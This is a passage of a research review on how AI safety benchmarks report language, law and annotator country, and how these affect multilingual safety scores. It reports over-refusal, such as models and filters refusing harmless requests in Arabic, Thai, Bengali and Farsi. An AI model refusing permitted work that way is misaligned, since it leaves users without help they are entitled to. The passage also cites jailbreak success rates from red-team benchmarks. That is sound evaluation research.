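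In *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use concealment*, Devereaux and colleagues (2004) asked authors directly and got answers about 98 trials. Among authors whose papers didn't mention allocation concealment, 96% said they had used it.

A Danish study by Pildal, Chan and colleagues (2005), *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols*, was much less reassuring. It went back to the 102 trials that Chan's team had used to study switched outcomes. The papers left concealment unclear for 96 of them. The protocols described an adequate method for 15 of those 96 and were also unclear for 80. Under looser criteria, which accepted sealed envelopes without further details, 83 papers were unclear, and the protocols described an adequate method for 33 of those.

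Pildal and colleagues also summarise two surveys of investigators, one by Hill and colleagues and one by Liberati and colleagues. The table collects all the results.

| Study | Second source | Papers that left concealment unclear | Share of those trials with adequate concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and colleagues | Protocols of one research network | 34 | 100% |
| Devereaux and colleagues | Authors' answers | About 55 | 96% |
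| Hill and colleagues | Authors' answers | 32 | 78% |
| Pildal and colleagues, loose criteria | Protocols | 83 | 40% |
| Liberati and colleagues | Authors' answers | 47 | 23% |
| Pildal and colleagues, strict criteria | Protocols | 96 | 16% |

The trials differed, which explains some of this range. The American network put every protocol through several rounds of review, and few research groups are as careful. The second sources also have different faults. Authors may not want to admit that they failed to conceal the allocation, since there is no good excuse for failing to do so. Besides the survey by Chan and colleagues, Pildal and colleagues cite another in which 28 of 35 researchers denied having unreported outcomes although their own protocols listed some. Protocols probably understate how often allocation was concealed, because a team can use opaque envelopes without mentioning them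 in its plan.

With results from 16% to 100% for one safeguard in one field, auditors of benchmarks have no rate that they could borrow.

The answers that Devereaux and colleagues collected also varied by safeguard. Blinding means keeping people unaware of which treatment a patient receives. Where papers didn't mention it, 79% of authors said they had blinded the people who assessed the outcomes, and 50% said they had blinded the data analysts. Only 20% said they had blinded the patients (with a wide confidence interval, 7% to 41%). Researchers who have gone to the trouble of making a convincing placebo probably mention it, so if a paper doesn't mention one, that is a fairly good sign that there wasn't one.

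Something similar might be true of benchmarks. A team would probably want readers to know that it had recruited annotators in six countries, but it might not think to mention that it took whoever was available on a work platform. Nobody seems to have tested this.

These comparisons also complicate the earlier finding that papers with missing descriptions tend to have more flattering results. *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials* (Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues, 2012) examined 429 cancer trials. Poorly reported concealment was associated with a 6% exaggeration of the treatment effect, but the association disappeared when the team judged the trials' actual methods. The omissions may have been harmless, or the team may have missed an effect because most of the trials were well run, which left few bad ones to compare. The measure of actual quality was also generous.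 *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*, a conference abstract on the same trials by Mhaskar, Magazin and colleagues, explains that the measure drew on either the protocol or the publication, so a safeguard could count even if the researchers had only planned it.

The opposite error is also possible, because authors sometimes report things they didn't do. *Randomized trials published in some Chinese journals* reports that only about 7% of the trials whose authors called them randomised met the criteria for genuine randomisation. Likewise, a code of "stated" in a benchmark audit describes only the text. If a paper mentions "native speakers in Hanoi", the auditor still hasn't confirmed that the speakers were there.

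### What a second source adds

An auditor can see what a second document adds by looking at trials reported both in a journal and in a public registry. In *Reporting and Representation of Participant Race and Ethnicity*, Lee, Narang and colleagues (2023) studied trials with children funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Researchers had published results for 208 trials, 185 in journal articles and 82 in the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. They reported the children's race in 160 of the articles (86%) and 77 of the registry entries (94%), a difference that chance could explain.

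The registry entries gave much more detail on race than the articles did. Researchers used the NIH's required racial categories in 61 of the 77 registry entries with data on race, but in only three of the 160 articles. In the articles they used 43 different schemes, most often just Black, White and other. The difference is probably due to the registry's structured tables for these data.

But none of the registry entries explained how the researchers determined a child's race, whereas 94 of the articles did, usually by saying that a parent had reported it. An auditor who relied on the registry alone would have concluded that nobody recorded how race was determined. The registry was also no help with most of the articles, because only 59 trials had results in both the registry and an article.

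Regulators' files also have gaps. *Does access to clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency reduce reporting biases?* compares the agency's documents with public ones for 17 trials of drugs that stimulate red blood cell production. In four trials, the agency's files showed that the randomisation or its concealment was adequate when the public documents left it unclear. In one trial, the public documents showed this and the agency's files left it unclear.

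Safety benchmarks have no registry, but auditors could try several other sources.

| Possible source | What it might reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Released items and labels | Language, dialect and some legal rules | Seldom identifies the annotators |
| Code repository or dataset card | Labelling guide, judge model's instructions, older datasets used | May describe a different version from the paper |
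| Application for ethics approval | Where and how the team planned to recruit | Rarely public, and many teams may not have needed one |
| Settings on a crowdwork platform | Countries from which workers could join | Covers who was eligible, not who took part |
| Letter to the authors | Anything they remember or kept on file | Few replies, some of them wrong |

Ethics applications and platform settings would be the most useful sources for finding the annotators' country, because the team wrote them before or during the work, but they are also the hardest to get. The Danish researchers could read protocols because two ethics committees opened their files. An auditor of benchmarks would need similar help from universities or the teams.

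Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, wanted to repeat experiments in which people had judged the output of language technology. They identified 116 suitable papers, all of which lacked needed details. When the team asked for these details, it received replies about only 45 papers (39%), according to Reiter (2023), who was part of the project, in *Unresponsive authors and experimental flaws*. Lee and colleagues had a response rate of 68% when they emailed investigators, but they asked only whether a trial had led to a publication.

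The wording of a letter probably matters too. "Where did your annotators live?" is neutral, while "Did you consider annotators outside the United States?" encourages the recipient to say yes.

### Items that can and cannot be recovered

An unstated language is the easiest gap to fill, because auditors can check the data, as Yong and colleagues did. The omission inconveniences readers but leaves almost no doubt about which language the benchmark uses.

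Labels sometimes give evidence of which country's law the annotators applied. Suppose a benchmark labels as "safe" a reply that tells a driver to stop at a red light, check that the road is clear and then turn right. This is legal in most of the United States, but in Germany it is legal only where a sign allows it. The label therefore suggests that the annotators weren't applying German law. It doesn't identify the law they did apply, because Canada and China also generally allow the turn.

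An auditor usually can't tell the annotators' country from the labels. A paper may mention that annotators earned 15 dollars an hour, but platforms pay people in many countries in dollars. Unless the team has released each annotator's country, the auditor has to find it in another document or ask the team.

A limit counts as stated only if it appears in the paper. If a paper includes no warning that its labels may not suit other countries, an auditor can record the warning as missing, even if the authors discussed the problem among themselves.

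Cochrane lets reviewers record an educated guess when a paper doesn't explain how patients were randomised. If an experienced trials unit published the paper in a journal with strict word limits, a reviewer can answer "probably yes" when asked whether the sequence was random. If the same investigators used a non-random method in other trials at about the same time, the reviewer can answer "probably no". Otherwise the answer is "no information".

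An audit could record a coder's guesses about missing details in a separate column, but they shouldn't replace "not stated". A coder who knows a famous laboratory's usual contractor would fill in more gaps for that laboratory than for a small team in Dhaka, making the famous laboratory's papers look more complete than they are.

### How far the missing answers could move the result

Suppose an audit covers 40 papers, each on a different benchmark with human annotators. Twelve papers state that their annotators were in the United States, and the other 28 don't state a country. What share of the 40 benchmarks had annotators outside the United States?

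Of the 40 benchmark teams, 12 reported using American annotators and 28 didn't say whether they did. If all 28 used American annotators, the share of benchmarks that didn't is 0%. If none of them did, it is 70% (28 out of 40). The audit alone can't narrow this range. Reporting that "100% of benchmarks used American annotators" would assume that the 28 teams resemble the other 12, and nothing in the data supports that.

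A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range. If 120 of 400 papers stated the country and all named the United States, the range would still be 0 to 70%, because its width equals the share of papers that don't state a country. This uncertainty is separate from sampling error, and an ordinary confidence interval around the twelve papers doesn't include it.

Letters to the authors would help. Suppose 11 of the 28 teams reply, about the rate that Reiter reports, and nine of them had annotators in the United States while two had them elsewhere. If the replies are right, at least two of the 40 benchmarks (5%) had annotators elsewhere. If all 17 teams that didn't reply did too, the total would be 19 (47.5%). The range is still wide, but the auditor can now rule out that a majority of the benchmarks had annotators elsewhere.

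The same calculation applies to the question-answering benchmarks that Kraft and colleagues audited. People wrote or labelled data for 29 of them, but only four papers gave a location, always in North America. The share with annotators outside North America could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 86% (25 of 29). Few people familiar with the field would believe the upper figure, but their doubt would come from background knowledge about who makes benchmarks, not from the audit.

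### When silence is a clue

Auditors can combine background knowledge with the audit if they state their assumptions. In an example with invented rates, 60 of 100 benchmarks have American annotators and 40 have annotators elsewhere. Authors leave out the annotators' country for 80% of the American benchmarks and 40% of the others.

| Annotators | Country stated | Country not stated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
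| United States | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Elsewhere | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

Of the 64 silent papers, 48 are about benchmarks with American annotators, so the chance that a silent paper's annotators are American is 75%. Before looking at the paper, the auditor would have put that chance at 60%. Silence is therefore some evidence that the annotators are American, but one silent paper in four would still be about a benchmark with annotators from elsewhere.

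In this example, 36 papers state their annotators' country, and 12 of those used annotators in the United States. An auditor who dropped the papers that don't state a country would wrongly conclude that two thirds of benchmarks have annotators outside the United States, when the true share is 40%.

The chance that a paper naming no country is American depends on how often authors leave out the country in American papers and in others. If the two rates were equal, the chance would be 60%, the same as for any other paper. If the rates were reversed, with the country missing from 40% of the American papers and 80% of the others, the chance would fall to 24 out of 56, or 43%.

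Nobody knows how often papers omit the country their benchmark comes from. To measure this for American benchmarks, an auditor needs a list that includes those whose papers don't name the country, but those are the benchmarks whose country is unknown. The studies of article titles suggest that researchers with American samples are less likely to name the country, but a paper can leave the country out of its title and still name it in the text.

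The audit by Kraft and colleagues doesn't settle the question either. Under the invented rates, four papers picked at random from those that state a country would all be American only about 1% of the time, yet all four in that audit named North America. This result is compatible with far more than 60% of those benchmarks being American, but also with American teams stating their country more often than in the example.

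Rates of silence probably also differ between kinds of document. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors describe annotators less fully when the annotators are evaluating a model's output than when they are building a dataset. A rate measured in papers that introduce benchmarks might therefore be too low for system cards.

An auditor could estimate the rates by choosing perhaps 30 of the papers that omit this information at random, then searching each paper's repository and contacting its authors and their university. Some teams would still never answer, but the gap would be smaller than if the auditor sent one email to every team.

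### From the annotators' country to an encoded assumption

Even if the auditor follows up and learns that every annotator of a benchmark lived in Chicago, this doesn't prove that the benchmark encodes an American assumption. The annotators may have worked from a guide to Portuguese law, or the items may all concern dangers that are the same everywhere, such as using a charcoal grill indoors. Conversely, annotators in Lagos may have applied a San Francisco company's usage policy, so their labels could reflect American assumptions.

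An audit of what papers report can only identify benchmarks that deserve a closer look. To show that a benchmark encodes an assumption, an auditor has to find an item whose label is right in some countries and wrong in others. The auditor can do this by reading the items with the relevant laws and customs in mind, or by asking people in other countries to relabel them. One such item is enough to prove that the benchmark contains the assumption, but not that the assumption noticeably changes any model's score.

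## Do these assumptions change a model's safety results?

A benchmark can contain a dozen items with American labels and still rank models correctly for France if those items make up a small share of the benchmark or if every model answers them alike. Researchers can check this by running the same models on two versions of the benchmark that differ in a single assumption, then comparing the models' failure rates and rankings.

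Suppose a benchmark includes a question about which radar detector to buy for a car and counts a helpful answer as safe. Drivers may use these devices in most US states, but France bans them. To test the effect of language, researchers would translate the question into French and keep the label. To test the effect of law, they would keep the question in English and relabel the models' existing English answers under French law.

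The table gives invented results for three models.

| Model | Failures, original version | Failures, changed version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 9% | +5 points |
| B | 6% | 7% | +1 point |
| C | 12% | 17% | +5 points |

Model A is the safest in the original version and Model B is the safest in the changed one, so a buyer's choice would depend on the version. If all three models had got worse by five points, their order would have stayed the same, but a regulator who allows at most 5% failures would still need to know about the change, because A would pass the original version and fail the changed one.

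A model may fail 40 out of 1,000 items in each version but not the same 40, so researchers should compare the versions item by item as well as by total.

### Translated items

Early tests with translated prompts found large gaps in safety results between languages. For MultiJail, first released in 2023, researchers translated 315 English prompts into nine languages. According to Mustafa and Wu, models gave harmful replies about three times as often in languages with little training data as in those with plenty.

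Averages hid some of these gaps. Vicuna's average of 69 in the 2024 results, for example, included a score of 18 in Bengali. Yong and colleagues therefore also reported each model's lowest score in any language, which changed the ranking. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2), but its lowest score was 62.6, in Bengali, while PaLM-2's was 70.1, in Japanese. Llama 2's average of 77.5 isn't comparable with either, because it leaves out Arabic and Bengali.

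Bad translations may have caused part of the early gaps. Mustafa and Wu report that adding rewriting and human correction cut the error rate in the Bengali translations for LinguaSafe, another multilingual benchmark, from 71% to 12%. Without those steps, the benchmark would partly have measured how models respond to garbled Bengali.

A newer test found smaller differences. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) describes a benchmark with 335 kinds of risk, most of them taken from government and company policies. Naphade tested 14 models on two prompts for each risk, in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A judge model scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

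GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had safety scores of 1.00 both in English and across all four languages, but only because filters on the companies' servers blocked every prompt before it reached the model, so these scores don't measure the models' own safety. The other 12 models scored an average of 0.03 lower across all four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 to 0.53. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.3 had no drop, and three models scored slightly higher.

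These figures understate the effect of language because the four-language average includes English. With equal numbers of prompts in each language, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average in the other three must have been (4 × 0.53 − 0.65) / 3, or about 0.49, which is 0.16 below its English score. The same correction raises the mean drop from 0.03 to about 0.04, which is still small. Each English score is based on 670 prompts and has a margin of error of about 0.03, so several of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

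Even so, the models' ranking changed. Among the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked fourth in English and tied for eighth across all four languages.

The small average doesn't show that the earlier problem has gone away, because Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese all have plentiful training data. It also doesn't show how these models would do in Bengali.

A gap of zero between a model's scores in two languages would not show that the benchmark's labels suit each country. If a model recommends a radar detector in both English and French, and both versions count this as safe, the scores match even though the French answer may help someone in Lyon break the law. The translated versions share their labels and harm taxonomy, so any mistake in these affects both scores and doesn't show up in the difference between them.

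National assumptions could affect results on AIR-BENCH Live, whose taxonomy pools the rules of many governments. The taxonomy marks one group of risks, "disrupting social order", as unique to China, but replies to prompts about those risks count towards the score in all four languages. A model that refuses these prompts equally often in Portuguese and English shows no language gap on them, whether or not people in Lisbon would want it to refuse.

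A model's safety results can change with register as well as language. Mustafa and Wu report that models which seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe replies at substantially higher rates in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. They used matched requests from IndoSafety, so a difference in topics can't explain the result.

### Local items in several languages

The largest drops come from safety filters, which check text for harmful content so that a product can block it. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) describe RabakBench, a test of such filters for Singapore, in *Lost in Localization*. They collected or generated 1,341 items in Singlish, translated them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil, and kept the original labels.

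Mustafa and Wu quote F1 scores for two of the 13 filters. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its warnings that are correct, and a perfect score is 100. WildGuard, which its makers evaluated only in English, scored 79 on Singlish and 2 on Tamil. The Tamil score means it caught only about 1% of the harmful Tamil items. Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails scored 67 on Singlish and 0.06 on Chinese.

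Poor translation is unlikely to explain such a collapse. Language experts rated the Chinese translations within 0.2 points of human-checked ones on a five-point scale, yet Amazon's filter missed almost everything in Chinese. The Tamil translations are harder to judge because the automatic measure of similarity in meaning that Chua and colleagues used probably works badly in Tamil. Even the human-checked Tamil translations scored 31 on it, compared with 73 for Malay.

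The high scores on Singlish are less impressive than they look. About 77% of the items are harmful, so a filter that flagged every item would have an F1 of about 87, higher than WildGuard's 79.

RabakBench also assumes that Tamil and Malay speakers would consider the same items harmful as Singlish speakers do, because the team copied the labels from the Singlish items to the translations. Three language models chose those labels by majority vote, and their agreement with Singlish-speaking experts on 50 examples was good (an average kappa of 0.70).

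The language of the request mattered much less in a test of large general models. For the cultural part of *XL-SafetyBench*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote everyday requests that contain a local taboo or legal trap as a minor detail. In an invented example, someone in France asks for help planning a dinner and mentions bringing the host chrysanthemums, which the French associate with death. A model passes if it points out the problem.

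Choi and colleagues gave ten models the same items in English and in the local language for seven countries. On average, the models noticed the problem about 47.5% of the time in both cases, but the results varied by country. The models did better in the local language for France, Germany and Spain, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, and better in English for India, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye, by 1.3 to 4.2 points. Choi and colleagues suggest that the English advantage may arise because much commentary on non-European customs is in English, but they treat the pattern as tentative because it covers only seven countries and the effects are small.

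The form of the question had a larger effect. The models recognised the problem 83% of the time when a short request was mainly about the taboo, and 50% of the time when the taboo was a detail in a longer task. Two benchmarks about the same customs could therefore give very different results for reasons unrelated to country or language.

### Language compared with local norms

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to separating language from content. It has three sets of items, each with matching versions in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. The first contains ordinary harmful and harmless prompts from English benchmarks. The second mentions local festivals, landmarks or public figures, but its intent is clear. The third is based on lists of things not to do in each country.

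The table gives average scores for how well filters and general models recognised harmful prompts.

| Items | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 88 | 82 |
| Local references, clear intent | 95 | 88 |
| Local norms and taboos | 52 | 46 |

Scores differ by about 6 points within each row, where only the language changes, and by about 36 points between the first and last rows, where the content changes, even in English. Local names did not lower the scores, which are highest in the second row. The filters performed poorly on items that required knowledge of what people in a country object to.

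Some of the 36 points probably come from the scoring method. A filter that guesses at random scores roughly the percentage of prompts that are harmful. In the first two sets, about half the prompts are harmful. In the third, the annotators labelled many prompts "sensitive" because no majority agreed, and Tasawong and colleagues counted these as safe. This lowers the share of harmful prompts, so a random guesser would score lower on the third set than on the first.

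In the third set, Thai annotators disagreed about whether criticism of the royal family is safe, so a filter can lose marks for an answer that many Thais would accept.

The team also gave three general models the items on local norms a second time, adding an instruction to consider the norms of the country concerned. SEA-LION, a model trained extensively on Southeast Asian text, improved by 3.5 points on the English prompts and 7.3 on the non-English prompts. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse on both. Telling a model which country's norms to consider may therefore help only if the model was trained on enough text about that country.

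### Items written for each country

Other researchers write separate items for each country, so the topics can be local but the versions are harder to compare. The second part of XL-SafetyBench has 450 jailbreak prompts for each of ten country-language pairs. Half of the themes are the same everywhere, and half are specific to the country, such as fraud involving *jeonse*, the large deposits that many South Korean tenants pay instead of rent. The table shows how often four of the ten general models gave harmful help in response to the prompts.

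| Model | United States | South Korea | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.4% | 4.9% | 1.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 38.9% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.4% | 61.8% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 45.3% | 50.2% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked above GPT-5.4 on the American prompts but below it on the Korean ones. Grok 4.20 ranked second of the ten models on the American prompts and fifth on the Spanish ones. But in every country, one of two Claude models had the lowest rate and Mistral Large 3 had the highest.

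If the Korean prompts were simply harder, every model should do worse on them, but the models' ranking needn't change. The changes in ranking are therefore better evidence than the averages that something about the country or language matters. They don't show what it is, because the language, topics and wording all change together. Each prompt had already worked against an older OpenAI or Google model, which may put those companies' newer models at a disadvantage.

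Choi and colleagues found that the prompts succeeded almost as often on shared themes (44.2%) as on local ones (45.3%). This comparison probably understates the effect of local content, since even the prompts on shared themes mention local banks, apps and institutions.

A model can also know local customs well and still be vulnerable to jailbreaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the ten models at noticing cultural problems (76%), but 43% of the jailbreak prompts worked on it. Choi and colleagues report the two results separately because a single "local safety" score would hide this difference.

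The models' safety rankings differed even more between legal systems. In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) turned court judgments into requests for help with a crime, 2,842 from China and 2,905 from the United States. They tested ten models, two of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 12 entries. Qwen-3 with reasoning ranked third on the Chinese requests, with 76% safe replies, and eleventh on the American ones, with 44%. OpenAI's o3-mini ranked eighth on the Chinese requests, with 60%, and second on the American ones, with 71%. GPT-4o gave safe replies to 57% of each set.

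The study doesn't isolate the effect of law, because the two sets of cases describe different crimes by different people. Isolating it would require testing models on the same conduct under both legal systems.

Differences in test items can reverse the usual effect of language. Mustafa and Wu describe a shared task on detecting hate speech in which the best system scored higher in Bodo, a language of northeast India with little training data, than in English (an F1 of 0.85 against 0.81). The Bodo items were easier, and the annotators agreed on them more often.

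Wang, Xie and colleagues also repeated the same requests while changing only the description of the user. On the Chinese requests, GPT-4o's share of safe replies was about 6 percentage points lower for elderly users than for young adults, and DeepSeek-R1's was about 5 points lower. The American results for age went in the same direction but could be due to chance. On the American requests, GPT-4o and o3-mini were significantly less safe when the user was not White. A benchmark that never describes the user may therefore miss failures that affect some groups more than others.

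### Judge models and human raters

A difference between languages can also come from the judge. Safety institutes and other government bodies from Asia, Europe, Africa, Australia and Canada examined this together. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports their tests of two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Native speakers checked the translations, and both people and a judge model rated the replies.

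Human raters judged an average of 85% of one model's replies and 74% of the other's acceptable. Results in the other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 points of it. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, by up to 8 points for one and 14 for the other.

The judge and the people disagreed about 18.9% of the Japanese replies, 15.0% of the Telugu ones and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones, but no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, the judge accepted a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. If every disagreement about Japanese were of this kind, the judge would have overstated the share of acceptable replies by almost 19 percentage points. That is more than the gap between English and any other language, so relying on this judge could hide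 a real difference or create a false one.

Newer judges have a similar problem. In XL-SafetyBench, GPT-5.2 disagreed with human annotators on 17% of sampled jailbreak replies. Choi and colleagues simulated random errors at the observed rates and found that the models' ranking stayed much the same. But they note that this doesn't rule out a judge being consistently more lenient in one language.

Human raters have limits too. Only one person rated the Farsi replies in the joint exercise, so any unusual view of harm that person held could be mistaken for an effect of language. The institutes also found that some annotators changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again.

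The Cantonese results show that similar overall rates can hide differences between individual replies. The models were about as likely to give an acceptable reply in English and an unacceptable one in Cantonese as the reverse, so the differences largely cancelled out in the totals. It's also doubtful how much the test measured Cantonese, because one model answered half of the prompts entirely in English and most of the rest in Mandarin.

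### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can look safer in one language because it refuses more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Few multilingual benchmarks would reveal this, as only five of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed measure over-refusal systematically. One of them, LinguaSafe, found that a Claude model gave fewer harmful replies in Arabic and Thai than in English but was also more likely to treat harmless requests in those languages as harmful. On a test with only harmful requests, the model would simply have looked safer in Arabic and Thai.

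Filters that block text with unfamiliar word patterns can be much worse. In another benchmark in the review, they rejected 87% of harmless questions in Bengali and 98% of those that mixed languages. In the joint exercise, one model often refused harmless questions in Farsi about intellectual property, and did so more than in English.

Models can also avoid harmful replies by failing to understand the request. The jailbreak prompts worked on CroissantLLM, a small French and English model, only 8% of the time, but 63% of its replies to them were irrelevant or incoherent and 29% were proper refusals. Choi and colleagues found the same weakness in several other models made for particular countries. They count such replies separately, but they don't test whether models refuse harmless requests.

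### Assumptions that nobody has changed alone

The table sorts the main assumptions by whether researchers have changed them while keeping the rest of the test the same.

| Assumption | Changed alone? | Effect on results |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Yes | Small for many large models, near-total failure for some filters |
| Register | Yes, in Indonesian | More unsafe replies to colloquial requests |
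| User's age or ethnicity | Yes, on Chinese and American requests | Up to about 6 points for age, significant for race on American requests |
| Local norms | No, the items also differed | Large, but mixed with differences in difficulty |
| Law behind the labels | Only for isolated items | Unknown |
| Harm taxonomy | No | Unknown |
| Annotators' country | Labels compared, models apparently not rescored | Unknown |

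The joint exercise contains one clear case of a legal assumption. A prompt meant to test whether models would help infringe copyright concerned *The Waste Land* by T. S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The person rating the Cantonese replies judged them for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The poem's copyright expired there at the start of 2016, so the request was harmless in Canada. In Britain, the copyright lasts until the end of 2035. This one item doesn't show how much relabelling would change a model's overall score.

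Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by taking several models' stored replies to a few hundred questions about alcohol, gambling, copyright and similar subjects, asking lawyers in two countries to label them, and scoring each model once with each country's labels. AIR-BENCH Live could help test the effect of the taxonomy, because its data include subsets for the governments whose rules led to each category. Researchers could score the same models on the American and Chinese subsets and check whether the models' ranking changes, though the prompts in the two subsets would still differ.

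No study described here has linked any of these effects to what benchmark papers report. Schulz and colleagues did this for medical trials. To do it for safety benchmarks, researchers would need the same models' scores on many benchmarks for the same hazard. They could then check whether benchmarks whose papers leave out the language, law or annotators' country give systematically different results.

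## Do checklists and reporting standards change what gets reported?

Journals and conferences could ask benchmark makers to state a benchmark's language, the law it assumes and its annotators' country, whether or not such omissions are associated with distorted results. Medical journals have made similar requests since the 1990s, and researchers have studied how authors respond.

### Medical journals that asked

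Trial reports have become more complete since the CONSORT checklist appeared, but that trend doesn't establish that the checklist was responsible. Talukdar, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of reporting quality of randomized controlled trials*, examined 55 trials of inulin-type fructans, a kind of dietary fibre. Trials published before 2010, when CONSORT was revised, reported an average of 12.3 of 36 checklist items, and later trials reported 20.8. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT weren't clearly better reported than the others, as they should have been if endorsement had caused the increase. After adjustment for the period and other features, they reported 1.09 times as many items (95% confidence interval 0.94 to 1.26).

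This is a weak test of endorsement because only 13 of the trials were from before 2010. The team also classified journals by their policy in June 2022, so a 2011 article counts as coming from an endorsing journal even if the journal adopted the checklist years later.

*Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), a much larger review, combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Trials in journals that endorsed CONSORT were reported more completely than trials in other journals on 25 of 27 measures, and five of the differences were significant at the strict 1% level. Trials in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe allocation concealment adequately. If 30% of trials elsewhere did so, about 54% in endorsing journals would.

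None of the 50 evaluations was a randomised experiment, however, and journals that endorse a checklist may also have more staff or stricter statisticians. Three of the review's five authors declared that they had led the development of CONSORT. Endorsement can mean only a recommendation in the instructions to authors, and Turner and colleagues couldn't find out which editors enforced the checklist. The evidence for other checklists is even weaker. According to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*, a review of nine guidelines by Stevens and colleagues was inconclusive.

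The best evidence comes from *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), an experiment on manuscripts reporting animal research. The researchers randomly divided 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE* into two groups. For half of the manuscripts, the journal asked authors to complete the ARRIVE checklist, the counterpart of CONSORT for animal research, and to give the page where the manuscript covered each item. Authors didn't know about the experiment, and the trained reviewers who assessed the 672 accepted manuscripts didn't know which authors had received the request.

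The request made very little difference. No manuscript in either group met all 38 requirements, and the median manuscript met 36.8% of them without the request and 39.5% with it. Only one requirement improved significantly. The share of manuscripts that described how the animals were kept, such as their food and hours of light, rose from 52% to 74%.

Authors returned a checklist for 301 of the 332 accepted manuscripts in the group that received the request. But nobody at the journal compared the checklists with the manuscripts, so an author could cite a page that lacked the information without consequence.

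The one success may be relevant to benchmarks. Authors can look up what their animals ate and add it to a finished manuscript, but they can't add a sample-size calculation they never made. A benchmark's language and its annotators' country are also easy to add late if the team recorded them. Ease isn't enough, though, since fewer than 3% of authors who received the request fully described the animals' housing, which they must also have known.

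Better forms don't necessarily help either. A British centre for reporting guidelines found in a pilot that authors didn't improve their manuscripts when told at submission which guideline to use. It then built the guidelines' items into writing templates, so that authors would see them while drafting. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025) reported the resulting randomised trial in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, and found no reliable improvement in completeness.

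Enforcement looks more promising. Hair and colleagues cite earlier work in which checking manuscripts against a guideline during peer review improved reporting. They also cite ten *Nature* journals where reporting improved more than at comparable journals after a checklist became compulsory at the first revision, though something else about the *Nature* journals could have contributed.

The wording of the questions matters too, because an editor can't enforce a requirement if two careful readers can't agree on whether a paper meets it. Hair and colleagues' reviewers agreed well on whether the title named the species (kappa = 0.90) but no better than chance on whether the paper specified the unit of analysis (kappa = −0.03).

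### What the AI forms ask for

AI researchers have designed many reporting forms of their own. In 2018 Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which describe a dataset's variety of language, the people who produced the text and the people who annotated it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets, which include questions about who collected the data and how they were paid. Datasheets list geographic coverage as one way to judge whether a sample is representative, but they have no separate question about language.

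The checklist for ACL conferences asks whether authors documented the languages in their data and reported annotators' basic demographic and geographic characteristics. The NeurIPS checklist covers crowd workers' instructions and pay but not where they live. ACL introduced its checklist partway through the period that Yong and colleagues studied, so their finding that half of English-only safety papers never mention English doesn't cleanly measure the checklist's effect. But most of those papers are recent, and many of their authors had probably answered the question about languages.

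Newer checklists focus on tests of particular models. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reports on AI evaluations, based on 25 earlier works and interviews with people in the field. It covers who evaluated the model, what they tested and how, what access they had, their conflicts of interest, and who reviewed the work. It includes the evaluators' cultural background and aggregate demographic data, but not the same information about the annotators who labelled the test items.

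BetterBench, one of the 25 works, lists 46 good practices for benchmarks. According to Staufer and colleagues' coding, it stresses the expertise of the people involved but never mentions reporting who supplied the human input to a test. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard, was written for evaluations of chemical and biological hazards, for which national law and custom matter least.

The form in *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a model's test results, has the clearest question about language. It includes a field for the languages in which the developer tested the model, because a claim to support many languages doesn't establish that anyone tested them. But this one field covers all the tests together. The sample card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, lists 63 languages and no safety evaluation. If someone later added a single safety score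 to that card, a reader might assume that it covered all 63.

The table shows what each form asks for. For Evaluation Cards, a newer system described below, it covers only the main headings.

| Form | Language | Country | Law behind the labels | People who labelled the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements | Yes, with the variety | Partly, through the variety and setting | No | Yes |
| Datasheets | No separate question | Only as an example | No | Role and pay |
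| ACL checklist | Yes | Yes, for annotators | No | Yes |
| NeurIPS checklist | No | No | No | Instructions and pay |
| Audit Cards | No | No | No | No, only the evaluators |
| EvalCards | Yes, for all tests together | No | No | No |
| Evaluation Cards | No heading | No heading | No heading | A heading on human subjects |
| VERSIO-AI | No | No | No | No |

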